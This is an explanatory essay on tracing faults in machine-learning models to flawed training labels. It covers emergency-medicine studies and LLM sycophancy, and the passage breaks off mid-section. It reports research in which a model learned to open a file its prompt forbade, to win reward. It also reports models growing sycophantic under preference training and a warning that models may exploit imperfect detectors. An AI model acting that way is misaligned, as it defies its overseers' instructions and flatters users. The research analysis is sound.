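Emergency doctors must decide which patients to test for a blocked coronary artery. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the heart's arteries. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure, but a missed blockage can kill. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used machine learning to look for mistakes in these decisions across 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital between 2010 and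 2015.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained the model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage, not to copy the doctors' decisions. The model used up to 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of a visit. Where its predictions differed from the doctors' decisions, the researchers looked at what later happened to the patients to see which had been right.

Unnecessary testing was the easier mistake to establish, because tested patients have results. Among the 10% of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% among the 10% with the highest. Mullainathan and Obermeyer calculated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained, a common limit for cost-effectiveness in medicine. The 20% of tests with the lowest predicted risk cost about $1.35 million per year of life gained.

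Missed cases are harder to find, since nobody knows what a test would have shown in a patient who never had one. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the model's highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons for not testing the rest. They could see and talk to the patient, and they often had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs to the model for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. If the original predictions had been right, there would have been about 2,700 undetected blockages among high-risk untested patients, in a sample where the doctors' tests had found 266.

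The researchers therefore examined the patients' health after the visit. In the highest-risk group of untested patients, 15.6% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when this risk exceeds 2%.

Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk to these patients, rather than recognised it and judged them too frail for treatment. A doctor who recognised the danger in a frail patient would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and helps in choosing medicines. But among high-risk patients who had received neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days.

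Differences between shifts provided more direct evidence, because patients seen by some triage teams go on to have more tests, and patients do not choose which team is on duty. High-risk patients who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points. Patients as a whole showed no detectable benefit. If the high-testing shifts had better staff, lower-risk patients would probably have done better too. The comparison is still weaker than a randomised trial, and it applies only to patients whose chance of a test depends on the shift.

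Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of statistical models of increasing complexity to find out why doctors err. The model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to most of the factors they considered but neglected many smaller ones. They also relied too much on typical symptoms and tested patients with chest pain especially often.

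A model trained to imitate these doctors would learn to test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Training on test results instead avoids copying the doctors' decisions, but those decisions still shape the data, because only patients they chose to test have results. The ECG comparison shows how much this can mislead a developer who trusts the model's predictions for untested patients.

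On shifts when doctors tested fewer low-risk patients, they also tested fewer high-risk ones. A general cut in testing, such as a hospital might seek by paying doctors in a way that discourages it, would therefore eliminate some of the most valuable tests along with the wasteful ones.

### A model that imitates triage nurses

Training a model to imitate clinicians can be a useful way to study them. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to reproduce the decisions of triage nurses, who rate the urgency of patients arriving at an emergency department. The scales in the study run from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

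The team had 144,888 usable records from Bordeaux University Hospital after excluding cases specific to one sex, such as pregnancy, and patients at level 1, whom staff often take straight to resuscitation. It used half of the records to train Mistral NeMo 12B, an open language model, to predict the nurse's score from the notes, vital signs and other details. On the other half, the model's agreement with the nurses was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In published studies, agreement between human experts ranges from 0.61 to 0.81.

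A second language model then turned each test record into a counterfactual pair, two versions of one case that differ only in the patient's sex. It did this by changing the sex field and every reference to sex in the notes. A researcher and an emergency physician checked 500 of the rewritten Bordeaux records and found no serious changes to the clinical information.

The team repeated the experiment on a Boston hospital's records from the MIMIC-IV research database. The table shows how the predicted scores changed.

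| | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in score | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Man's record rewritten as a woman's: less urgent | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Man's record rewritten as a woman's: more urgent | 3.6% | 12.8% |
| Woman's record rewritten as a man's: less urgent | 3.8% | 13.3% |
| Woman's record rewritten as a man's: more urgent | 4.6% | 15.7% |
| Net disadvantage to the female version (percentage points) | 1.1 | 2.2 |

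Most of the changes cancelled out, but the female version was rated less urgent more often than the male version, by about one pair in 90 in Bordeaux and one in 46 in Boston. The average difference in Bordeaux was 0.011 of an urgency level, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter clinically for any individual patient.

Both versions describe the same case, so the difference can't come from men arriving at hospital more seriously ill. The difference also doesn't show which version has the right score. Nurses often err towards urgency on purpose, to avoid missing a patient who is about to get worse, so the model may have learned both extra caution about men and too little caution about women.

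Another test of whether the difference came from the nurses' decisions used the nurse's sex, which the Bordeaux records include and the model was given. When a female nurse had assessed the patient, changing the patient's sex in the record from male to female moved the score towards less urgent by a net 1.6 percentage points, and changing it from female to male moved the score towards more urgent by 1.0. For patients assessed by male nurses, both effects were close to zero. Random errors in the model would be unlikely to follow the nurse's sex in this way. But male nurses had assessed only about a fifth of the patients, so the model had fewer of their decisions to learn from, and the study does not explain why the two groups would differ.

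The difference might also have come from the language model's earlier training on general text. To check this, the team trained a smaller model from scratch using only the hospital's data. Its imbalance between the sexes was close to the main model's when scores became less urgent (1.0 percentage points compared with 1.1), but smaller when scores became more urgent (0.4 compared with 1.0). Most of the imbalance could therefore come from the hospital's records, although general training may have added to it.

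The team also removed all signs of sex from the Boston records and retrained the model. The gap between men's and women's average predicted scores fell from 0.033 of a level to 0.0005, and agreement with the nurses' scores rose slightly. The nurses' scores in the training data were unchanged, but the new model lacked the information it would need to score men and women differently. The team did not repeat this test in Bordeaux.

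Such tests are sensitive to how the records are altered. Scores tended to become less urgent when the team changed only the sex field in the Bordeaux records, and more urgent when it changed only the notes, for both male and female patients. Either change makes a record contradict itself, with "male" in one place and "she" in another, and the contradiction itself may have affected the scores.

Guerra-Adames and colleagues warn repeatedly that their experiment measures how a model responds to written records, not what nurses do at the bedside. A nurse also hears the patient's voice and sees whether the patient is in distress, and the model gets neither. The model may exaggerate patterns that are weaker in the nurses' own decisions, and the team did not repeat the training to see whether the result was stable. The Boston notes were written at discharge, so they were a poor match for what a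 triage nurse knew, even after the team cut the irrelevant sections.

The team calculates that a 1.1-point difference would mean about 110,000 lower-urgency scores for women in France each year, but advises readers to give the figure little practical weight. It proposes that clinicians score the original and rewritten records again, without knowing the patient's sex, to test whether nurses treat the sexes differently.

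### Models that never learned from the hospital

A model can also show bias against female patients without being trained on the hospital's decisions. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five general-purpose language models on short case descriptions drawn from the same Boston hospital's emergency records. The models received instructions for assigning a triage level but no examples of the nurses' scores. The descriptions in each of the 9,346 counterfactual pairs differed in the patient's gender and invented first name.

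The five models changed their scores in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. Young and Matthews had set 5% in advance as the limit for random variation, so they conclude that all five are sensitive to gender. Another of their experiments, in which they removed the name, age and gender from every pair, casts doubt on this conclusion. The two texts in each pair should then be practically identical, so any difference between their scores is mostly random variation between runs.

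The last column below shows the net disadvantage to the female version, the same measure as in the table for Bordeaux and Boston. It is calculated from the published rate of changed scores and the published ratio between the two directions of change. A minus sign means the male version was at a disadvantage.

| Model | Scores changed | Scores changed with name, age and gender removed | Net disadvantage to the female version (percentage points) |
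|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 |

Nemotron-3-Super's apparent bias in the first column, the highest of any model, mainly reflects unstable scores, since it was even less consistent when it had no information about gender. The net figure is a better guide to bias because random changes should go in both directions equally often. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash clearly disadvantaged women, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so more than either of the models trained to imitate nurses. That comparison is rough because Young and Matthews used shorter descriptions and a different mix of cases.

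The bias was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version as less urgent in 10. For Gemini-3-Flash, the ratio was nearly five to one.

Gemini-3-Flash's bias against women was not a simple copy of the disparity researchers have found among human clinicians' patients, because it appeared at different ages. In research on heart attacks, younger women fare worst relative to men of the same age. The model showed no disadvantage for women under 45, but among patients aged 65 and over it rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the male version.

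The two biased models also differed in what triggered the bias. When Young and Matthews changed the patient's gender but kept the original name, DeepSeek-V3.1 still disadvantaged women, while Gemini-3-Flash favoured neither sex. Telling the models to ignore demographic details reduced the imbalance in Gemini-3-Flash but had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.1.

A hospital that buys such a model and finds that it rates women as less urgent can't conclude that its own nurses do the same. The bias may have come from text the developer collected elsewhere, or from a later stage of the developer's training. The results also matter for the Bordeaux experiment. Mistral NeMo was a general-purpose model before the team trained it on the hospital's records, so the comparison with a model trained from scratch was necessary.

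### Three flaws in clinical records

Cross and colleagues warn that labels from medical experts may reflect the experts' cognitive biases or substandard care. The studies of hospital data suggest that flaws in labels can be divided more finely, by what the clinicians or developers got wrong.

| Flaw | Case | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Care programme | The developer predicted cost, which differs between equally ill patients | Diagnoses and laboratory results |
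| Biased judgment | Testing for heart attack, and possibly triage | Doctors misjudged risk, and nurses may have rated women as less urgent | Patients' later health; for triage, only the behaviour of a model |
| Inadequate professional standard | Knee X-rays | Radiologists used a scale that leaves out some signs of pain | Patients' own reports |

A model can have a *wrong target* even when the records are accurate. Here, the developer mistakenly treated cost as a measure of need. The insurers' cost figures were correct, so checking every bill again would not have changed who entered the programme.

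*Biased judgment* means that clinicians systematically depart from a standard they themselves accept. The emergency doctors failed to test patients whose risk was well above the threshold in their own clinical rules. Much of this bias came from using too simple a picture of risk, and bias in this sense need not involve prejudice.

An inadequate professional standard is harder for people in the profession to notice, because doing their job well means following it. More training in using the grading scale would make radiologists' grades more consistent without improving the scale.

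A single case can involve more than one of these flaws. Doctors' biased judgments about Black patients may account for part of the difference in spending behind the care programme, and giving the software a new target does not change those judgments. The classification of the triage case is provisional. In the other three cases, researchers could measure the patient's condition independently of the decision or grade in question. No such measure exists for triage, where even experts have no agreed way to establish a patient's correct score.

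## How can one tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what it was taught?

Chatbot developers seldom have independent evidence like the health outcomes in the hospital studies, so they have to trace faults less directly. Five tests can help, but each covers only part of the question and can give a misleading result.

### Does the signal reward the behaviour?

The easiest test uses matched pairs from data the developer already has. The two responses in each pair answer the same prompt and are as similar as possible, except that one shows the bad behaviour. The developer checks which response the raters preferred, and then which one the reward model scores higher.

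If the raters preferred the bad response, training on their choices tends to make the fault more common. Shapira and colleagues call a systematic tilt in a reward learned from preferences a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. If the raters had no such preference but the reward model still scores the bad response higher, the reward model learned poorly from its data. When a program checks the answers, for example by running tests on code, a tilted reward means someone specified the check badly.

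A negative result does not entirely rule out the data as the cause. According to the Meta study of preference data, a model can learn to agree too readily even from sound ratings if most users in the data were right.

A positive result shows only that the signal could have caused the fault. Yang and colleagues found that their preference data leaned towards sycophancy, but before preference training their models' scores on each sycophancy test were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. The models had also trained on 7 to 43 times as many written answers as preference examples. In each model family, the four datasets with the strongest traces of sycophancy were collections of written answers. These often contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

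### Does the behaviour depend on who produced the signal, or how?

A fault that comes from the way a model learns should be about equally strong whoever supplied the labels, so if it is strong with one group's labels and weak with another's, the labels are probably responsible. The triage researchers reasoned this way when they compared patients assessed by female and male nurses.

The same people can also produce different signals under different conditions. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit by Agan and colleagues of two Facebook algorithms. One ranks posts from a user's friends by how likely the user is to engage with them, and the other suggests new friends. The post ranking placed Black friends' posts lower for White users in the United States, and Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users in India, even after the researchers allowed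 for users' interest in the content. The friend suggestions did not show the same pattern.

Kleinberg and colleagues' explanation is that people respond to posts almost automatically, which makes them favour their own group, but choose friends more deliberately. The two algorithms differ in other ways too, but in a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase the bias in people's choices.

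Finding no difference between raters is weak evidence that the labels are sound, since shared working conditions can bias all the raters in the same way, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note. If every rater has forty seconds per pair, the developer must change the limit to learn whether it affects the labels.

### Does the behaviour disappear when the suspected cause does?

A more direct test is to remove the suspected cause, retrain the model and see whether the fault goes away. Because losing any data can change a model, the test needs a control in which the model is retrained without an equally large random part of the data. If only the targeted removal fixes the fault, that is strong evidence that the suspected cause is the real one. In the Boston triage records, for example, removing all signs of the patient's sex almost closed the gap between men's and women's average predicted scores.

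A failed removal proves much less than a successful one. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose sycophancy they trace to training on preference pairs. They used the model's internal activity to identify suspect examples and removed up to 60,000 of them. This had only a weak effect on sycophancy, although the same method worked well against other unwanted behaviours.

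In the reverse experiment, models trained on the pairs that looked most sycophantic were not meaningfully more sycophantic than models trained on random pairs from the same collection. Selecting pairs the same way from a more general preference dataset did make models more sycophantic.

Blank and colleagues conclude that a model can pick up sycophantic agreement from the model that wrote its training responses, even through response pairs that look neutral. If a developer removes the obviously sycophantic examples and sees no change, the cause may therefore still be in the remaining data. The particular training algorithm was not the cause either, since sycophancy was as high or higher with six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses.

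### Does a model that never saw the signal behave the same way?

If a model has the fault before it is trained on the suspected signal, at least part of the fault has another source. If the fault appears only afterwards, something in the later training caused it, though not necessarily that signal. For a chatbot, the natural comparison is with its *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained on instructions or ratings.

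Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of open models from five families. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as "I think the answer is B".

Yao and colleagues measured how far a user's hint shifted each model towards the suggested answer, and compared models at equal levels of confidence. Counting changed answers would have been misleading, because a model changes its answer only when the hint outweighs its original confidence. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and answer B 10%, so the right answer leads by ln(80/10), or 2.1. Another model gives them 50% and 25%, a lead of 0.7. If a hint that B is correct moves both models 1.5 towards B, only the second changes its answer, though the hint influenced both equally.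 Training after the base stage made the models' leads about two to twenty times larger, so released models could look less sycophantic than their base models even if the user's claim influenced them no less.

One study found that two habits, both known as sycophancy, have different origins. When the hint came with the question, every base model deferred to it, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The team compared ten pairs of hints across the models and datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same hint had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. Some of this deference has little to do with people, since the bare statement "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

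The other habit is backing down when a user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on the questions they had been least sure of, and between 6% and 52% even on the fifth of questions they had been most sure of.

Training after the base stage therefore produced this habit, but human preferences may not be the cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest after the model had learned to imitate written answers, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 percentage points, during reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which came after preference training.

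The base and released models can also differ in degree. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, before and after this later training. The ten early heads with the strongest effects in the released model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. Because these heads were chosen for their strength in the released model, the comparison is biased towards showing a larger effect there, but the base model does seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

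### Is the model or the human closer to an independent outcome?

When the model and people disagree, later events may show which was right. If the model was right, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model often was about heart attacks, the human judgments need review. If the people were right, the model is at fault. If the model reproduces the people's judgments and the outcome contradicts both, the fault is in the training signal.

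Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the last case with an imaginary robot umpire in baseball. Whether a pitch counts as a strike depends on the strike zone, which the rulebook defines as a rectangle. The zone umpires actually call is an irregular oval, wider and shorter than the rectangle. A robot trained on those calls would learn the oval and do very well when tested on more of them. Someone would have to measure where the ball went to discover the error.

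A good outcome measure is hard to find. Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a biopsy result, which looks like a physical fact, is often a pathologist's judgment. For the Facebook audit, researchers surveyed users, who said they valued posts from both groups about equally. This suggests the ranking did not reflect users' considered wishes, though people may be reluctant to admit they favour their own group.

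### The pharmacy's assistant, test by test

Suppose the chain runs the five tests on the pharmacy assistant, again with invented numbers. It writes 500 questions about painkillers that would prompt a pharmacist to ask about the customer's health. The assistant gives a dose without asking in 90% of cases.

| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | In 800 pairs that differ only in this respect, raters chose the immediate dose 75% of the time | The ratings reward the fault |
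| Different raters | Former pharmacy staff chose the immediate dose 45% of the time and other raters 85%. Copies trained on each group's choices gave it in 46% and 97% of cases | Knowledge of medicines affects the signal |
| Removal | Without the 800 pairs, the rate falls from 90% to 62%. Without 800 random pairs, it stays at 90% | These pairs caused much of the fault but not all of it |
| Model without the signal | The model that the chain licensed, before any training on the ratings, gave an immediate dose in 55% of cases | The habit was already common |
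| Outcome, painkillers | Pharmacists phone 400 customers who received an immediate dose and find that it was unsafe for 32 of them | The raters and the assistant were both wrong |
| Outcome, pregnancy | When customers said they were pregnant, raters preferred the draft with a question 80% of the time, but the assistant gave an immediate dose in 30 of 50 cases. Pharmacists agree with the raters | The assistant failed to learn what the raters wanted |

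Together, the results show that the chain licensed a model that already tended to skip the question, and that training on the ratings made this tendency much worse. A developer who tested only the licensed model might blame its supplier, and one who looked only at the matched pairs might blame the raters. If the chain had hired only former pharmacy staff as raters, the assistant would still have skipped the question in 46% of cases, because their slight preference for asking would have reduced the original tendency only a little.

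The ratings on the pregnancy questions were sound, so replacing the raters would not help. Either the reward model saw too few pairs of drafts on pregnancy to learn the raters' preference, or it learned the preference and the assistant did not. The chain can tell by checking which draft the reward model scores higher.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

The first four tests can show that raters' choices produced a habit, but not that the raters made a mistake. Perhaps they want quick answers. To call their choices mistaken, the developer has to know what the raters were trying to achieve, which it can't learn from the choices alone.

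Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in a general form. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observed behaviour is p(R). For any behaviour and any R whatever, there is some p that connects them. In the case of a rater who chose the immediate dose, at least two accounts fit:

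- The rater wants the immediate dose and chooses what they want.
- The rater wants the question about kidneys and chooses the opposite of what they want.

More data will not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Acting on the wrong account of what the person wants can also do serious harm. Whatever policy a machine follows, the person could want things that would make that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

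Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, gives little reason to reject the second account of the rater, even though that account seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let −R be the reward function R with every value reversed, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its reverse. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the original behaviour. Adding two minus signs makes a program barely longer, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

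Some other useless accounts are even harder to exclude. One says the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Another says the person's only wish is to do exactly what they do. A programmer could produce either by adding a line or two to a program that describes the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account to be longer than these, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

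They argue for this last point but do not prove it, so the sensible account might still be the shortest program that generates human behaviour. Even then, the version with reversed signs would be almost as short.

### Which assumptions help?

People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, which no amount of observation could supply, about what others tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*.

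RLHF already assumes that raters choose what they want, apart from random slips. A better assumption for the pharmacy chain might be that people choose more wisely when they have more time and information. If raters chose the immediate dose 75% of the time when given forty seconds but only 40% when given five minutes, the chain could use this assumption to treat the difference as error. Without it, the result would show only that raters choose differently when they have more time.

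It can also help to know how a person reached a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob, instead of folding. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that her hand is better. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win and believe, from his manner, that his hand is better. An observer who could interpret her reasoning correctly could tell which explanation is right.

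Kleinberg and colleagues describe a similar problem, drawing on psychology. They call it an *inversion problem* when the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but the data record only behaviour. Their example is a "smart pantry" that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags in the house. Because these run out quickly, the pantry orders larger ones. It predicts very well what the owner will eat, but the owner wishes it would stop ordering the larger bags.

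The same gap exists between what a radiologist writes and what that radiologist would conclude when rested and attentive. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. They know of no algorithm that accounts for this, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

They suggest three aids:

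- *Several measures of behaviour.* Clicking on an article is more automatic than reading it to the end. Where the two diverge, clicks are a poor guide to what people want.
- *Small surveys.* A company can ask a few thousand users what they value, learn how the answers relate to behaviour and apply the result to millions.
- *A mathematical model of the bias.* Even the most careful behaviour on record may be somewhat automatic, so researchers need a theory to estimate what people would do with more thought.

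Search engines show that a partial solution can be useful. People click on the top results partly because they are at the top. Researchers measured this effect with eye-tracking and used the measurements to correct the rankings, without understanding everything about how searchers think.

Each of the three aids brings in an assumption, so this success is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann. Kleinberg and colleagues define a preference as what someone would choose more deliberately and consciously, and admit that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. A person might reasonably reply that their spontaneous choices reflect their real preferences. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people reconsider their choices. This would give people more say in what counts as a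 mistake.

### Would a better model have ignored the bias?

One objection to blaming the training signal is that biased data never fully explain a failure. Raters may slightly prefer flattering answers, but a model with common sense should not turn that slight preference into extreme flattery. If it does, it has generalised badly, and the fault lies in the model.

The objection treats two different failures as one. With a *wrong objective*, training rewards something the developers did not want. With *wrong generalisation*, training rewards the right thing, but the model learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give examples of wrong generalisation from several kinds of deep learning system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that is rewarded only for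 collecting a coin. In training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, so the agent learned to go to the end of the level.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes wrong generalisation in this sense from incompetence in unfamiliar situations. It warns that the usual improvements may not help, because an agent that plans better will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

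A developer can tell the two failures apart by checking what reward the bad response would earn in the case where the model failed. In the painkiller questions, the immediate dose earns the higher reward, so the objective is wrong. If the reward model correctly gives a higher score to asking a pregnant customer for more information, the assistant has generalised badly from its training. If the reward model scores the immediate dose higher there too, the reward model has generalised badly from the ratings and given the assistant a wrong objective.

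When the objective is wrong, Shapira and colleagues' amplification result answers the objection well, because it assumes a model that optimises its reward perfectly and makes no generalisation errors. The pharmacy raters' preference adds 1.10 points to the reward for an immediate dose. With a training strength β of 1.82, this multiplies the odds of an immediate dose by about 7.4 and raises its rate from 55% to 90%. An assistant that used common sense and asked about kidneys more often would do worse on the objective the chain had set.

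The objection is still partly right, because a model with better knowledge or gentler training would have changed less. It is strongest when a model applies a leaning to cases unlike any the raters saw, since the ratings alone do not determine what it should do there.

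## What does a correction to the model or the data leave in place?

A developer who has traced a fault to the raters may still choose to repair the model or the data, since collecting new ratings is slow and expensive. Either repair works only if the developer knows something specific about the flaw.

| Correction | What the developer must know | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | How to describe the unwanted behaviour | Tell the assistant to ask about kidney disease first |
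| Removing an input | Which input carries the flaw, and everywhere it appears | No input to remove |
| Penalty in the reward | How to recognise the behaviour, and when it is wrong | Deduct points for a dose given without a question |
| Noise-tolerant loss | That raters' errors are random and not too common | Assume that one choice in ten is a slip |
| Filtering or reweighting | Which items carry the flaw | Drop pairs in which the immediate dose won |

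### Instructions and inputs

An instruction takes minutes to write and can curb a trained habit, but the habit stays in the model. OpenAI used an instruction to curb GPT-4o's flattery overnight. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to accept harmful requests, raising its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse them lowered the rate only to 26.2%.

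Training can also override an instruction that is in the prompt from the start. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle whose answer lay in a file that the prompt told it not to open. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle in few attempts. Within about ten training updates, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from 15% to 100%.

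Removing an input works if the flaw depends on that input, as it did when researchers took patients' sex out of the Boston triage records. Removing race would not have helped the care programme, because its software never used it. For sycophancy, the input to remove would be the user's mistaken belief, but an assistant has to receive that belief to correct it.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest change to the trained model that keeps it from agreeing more often than it did before RLHF.

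If ordinary RLHF does not raise the rate of agreement with a false belief in a prompt, no change is necessary. If it does, the task is to find the probabilities closest to the RLHF result in Kullback–Leibler divergence that keep agreement at or below the base model's rate.

The divergence comes from changes in the overall rate of agreement and from changes in the relative probabilities of answers within the agreeing group or within the correcting group. Changes within the groups don't help meet the constraint, so the best solution avoids them. It lowers the probabilities of all agreeing answers by one common factor and raises those of all correcting answers by another, so that the rate of agreement equals the base rate.

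Subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing answer has exactly this effect. Let m₁ be the base model's average of e^(β × r) over agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over correcting answers. RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ / m₀, and the penalty has to cancel that factor:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

If every agreeing answer scores 0.2 more than every correcting one, the penalty λ is 0.2, and a model that agreed 30% of the time before training still does afterwards, whatever the strength of training β. When scores vary within the groups, λ depends on β. In the earlier example of a rare but excellent correction, λ is 0.37 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 1, where training already favours the corrections. A developer who changes β therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

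Calculating λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not apply to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty limits only the average agreement across those prompts, so agreement can still rise on some of them.

The proof assumes that every answer either agrees or doesn't, that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the developer can tell which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Recognising endorsement is the hardest requirement to meet in practice, because users often imply a belief without stating it and a neutral answer can look much like a mild endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

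Even a perfect penalty would only restore the base model's behaviour. In the pharmacy, a penalty of 1.10 points would lower the rate of immediate doses from 90% to the licensed model's 55%.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment on a similar one. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to detect sycophancy inside a reward model, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then asked a chatbot to comment on 300 poems, each of which the user claimed to like or dislike. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments made the comments depend more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the penalised one. The experiment covered only one form of sycophancy and selected among finished answers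 without training the chatbot.

Fel and colleagues had less success in a harder test, where they tried to stop OLMo 3 7B from becoming more sycophantic during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They compared a penalty on individual examples, filtering, and a training prompt designed to keep sycophancy from spreading. All three reduced sycophancy only about as much as they reduced learning in general, so training more gently could have achieved the same result.

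A penalty on the model's internal computation worked. The team found a pattern of activity that distinguishes sycophantic replies from others, and penalised the model when its preference for the chosen response depended on that pattern. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept nearly all the gains in ability from DPO. The method also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Finding the pattern requires examples of sycophantic replies, but the developer doesn't have to know where the flaw lies in the preference data.

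### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Raters sometimes press the wrong button, and several training methods allow for this. *PORT* (2026) sorts them into label smoothing, which reduces the influence of labels that may be reversed, filtering, and reweighting. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) instead corrects the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Suppose each recorded choice has a known probability ε of being the reverse of what the rater meant. If L is the usual loss for the recorded choice and L′ the loss for the opposite choice, the corrected loss is

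((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random labeling errors, this loss equals the loss that error-free labels would have given. At ε = 0.5, the labels are pure noise and the denominator is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

The formula makes a shared bias worse. In the pharmacy, raters chose the immediate dose 75% of the time. With ε set to 0.1, the formula treats some of the choices for the question about kidneys as mistakes and estimates the true share for the immediate dose at 81%, since 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.19 is about 0.75. The gap in reward grows from 1.10 to 1.47, and the same strength of training now produces immediate doses about 95% of the time instead of 90%.

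*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to know ε by using losses for which L and L′ always add to a constant K. Reversing a random share ε of the labels then changes the average loss from R to (1 − 2ε)R + εK. If ε is below one half, the reward function with the lowest average loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest on noisy labels.

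Their motivating example is a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answer to an older model's, whatever its quality. Their guarantee doesn't cover this rater, because it requires each type of error to occur less than half the time, and this rater is wrong every time the older model does better.

Experiments show the same weakness when errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels to favour shorter responses. When 20% or more were reversed, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than ordinary DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no method can undo reversals on close calls, where the label is the only sign of which response is better.

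### Filtering a flaw that no single example shows

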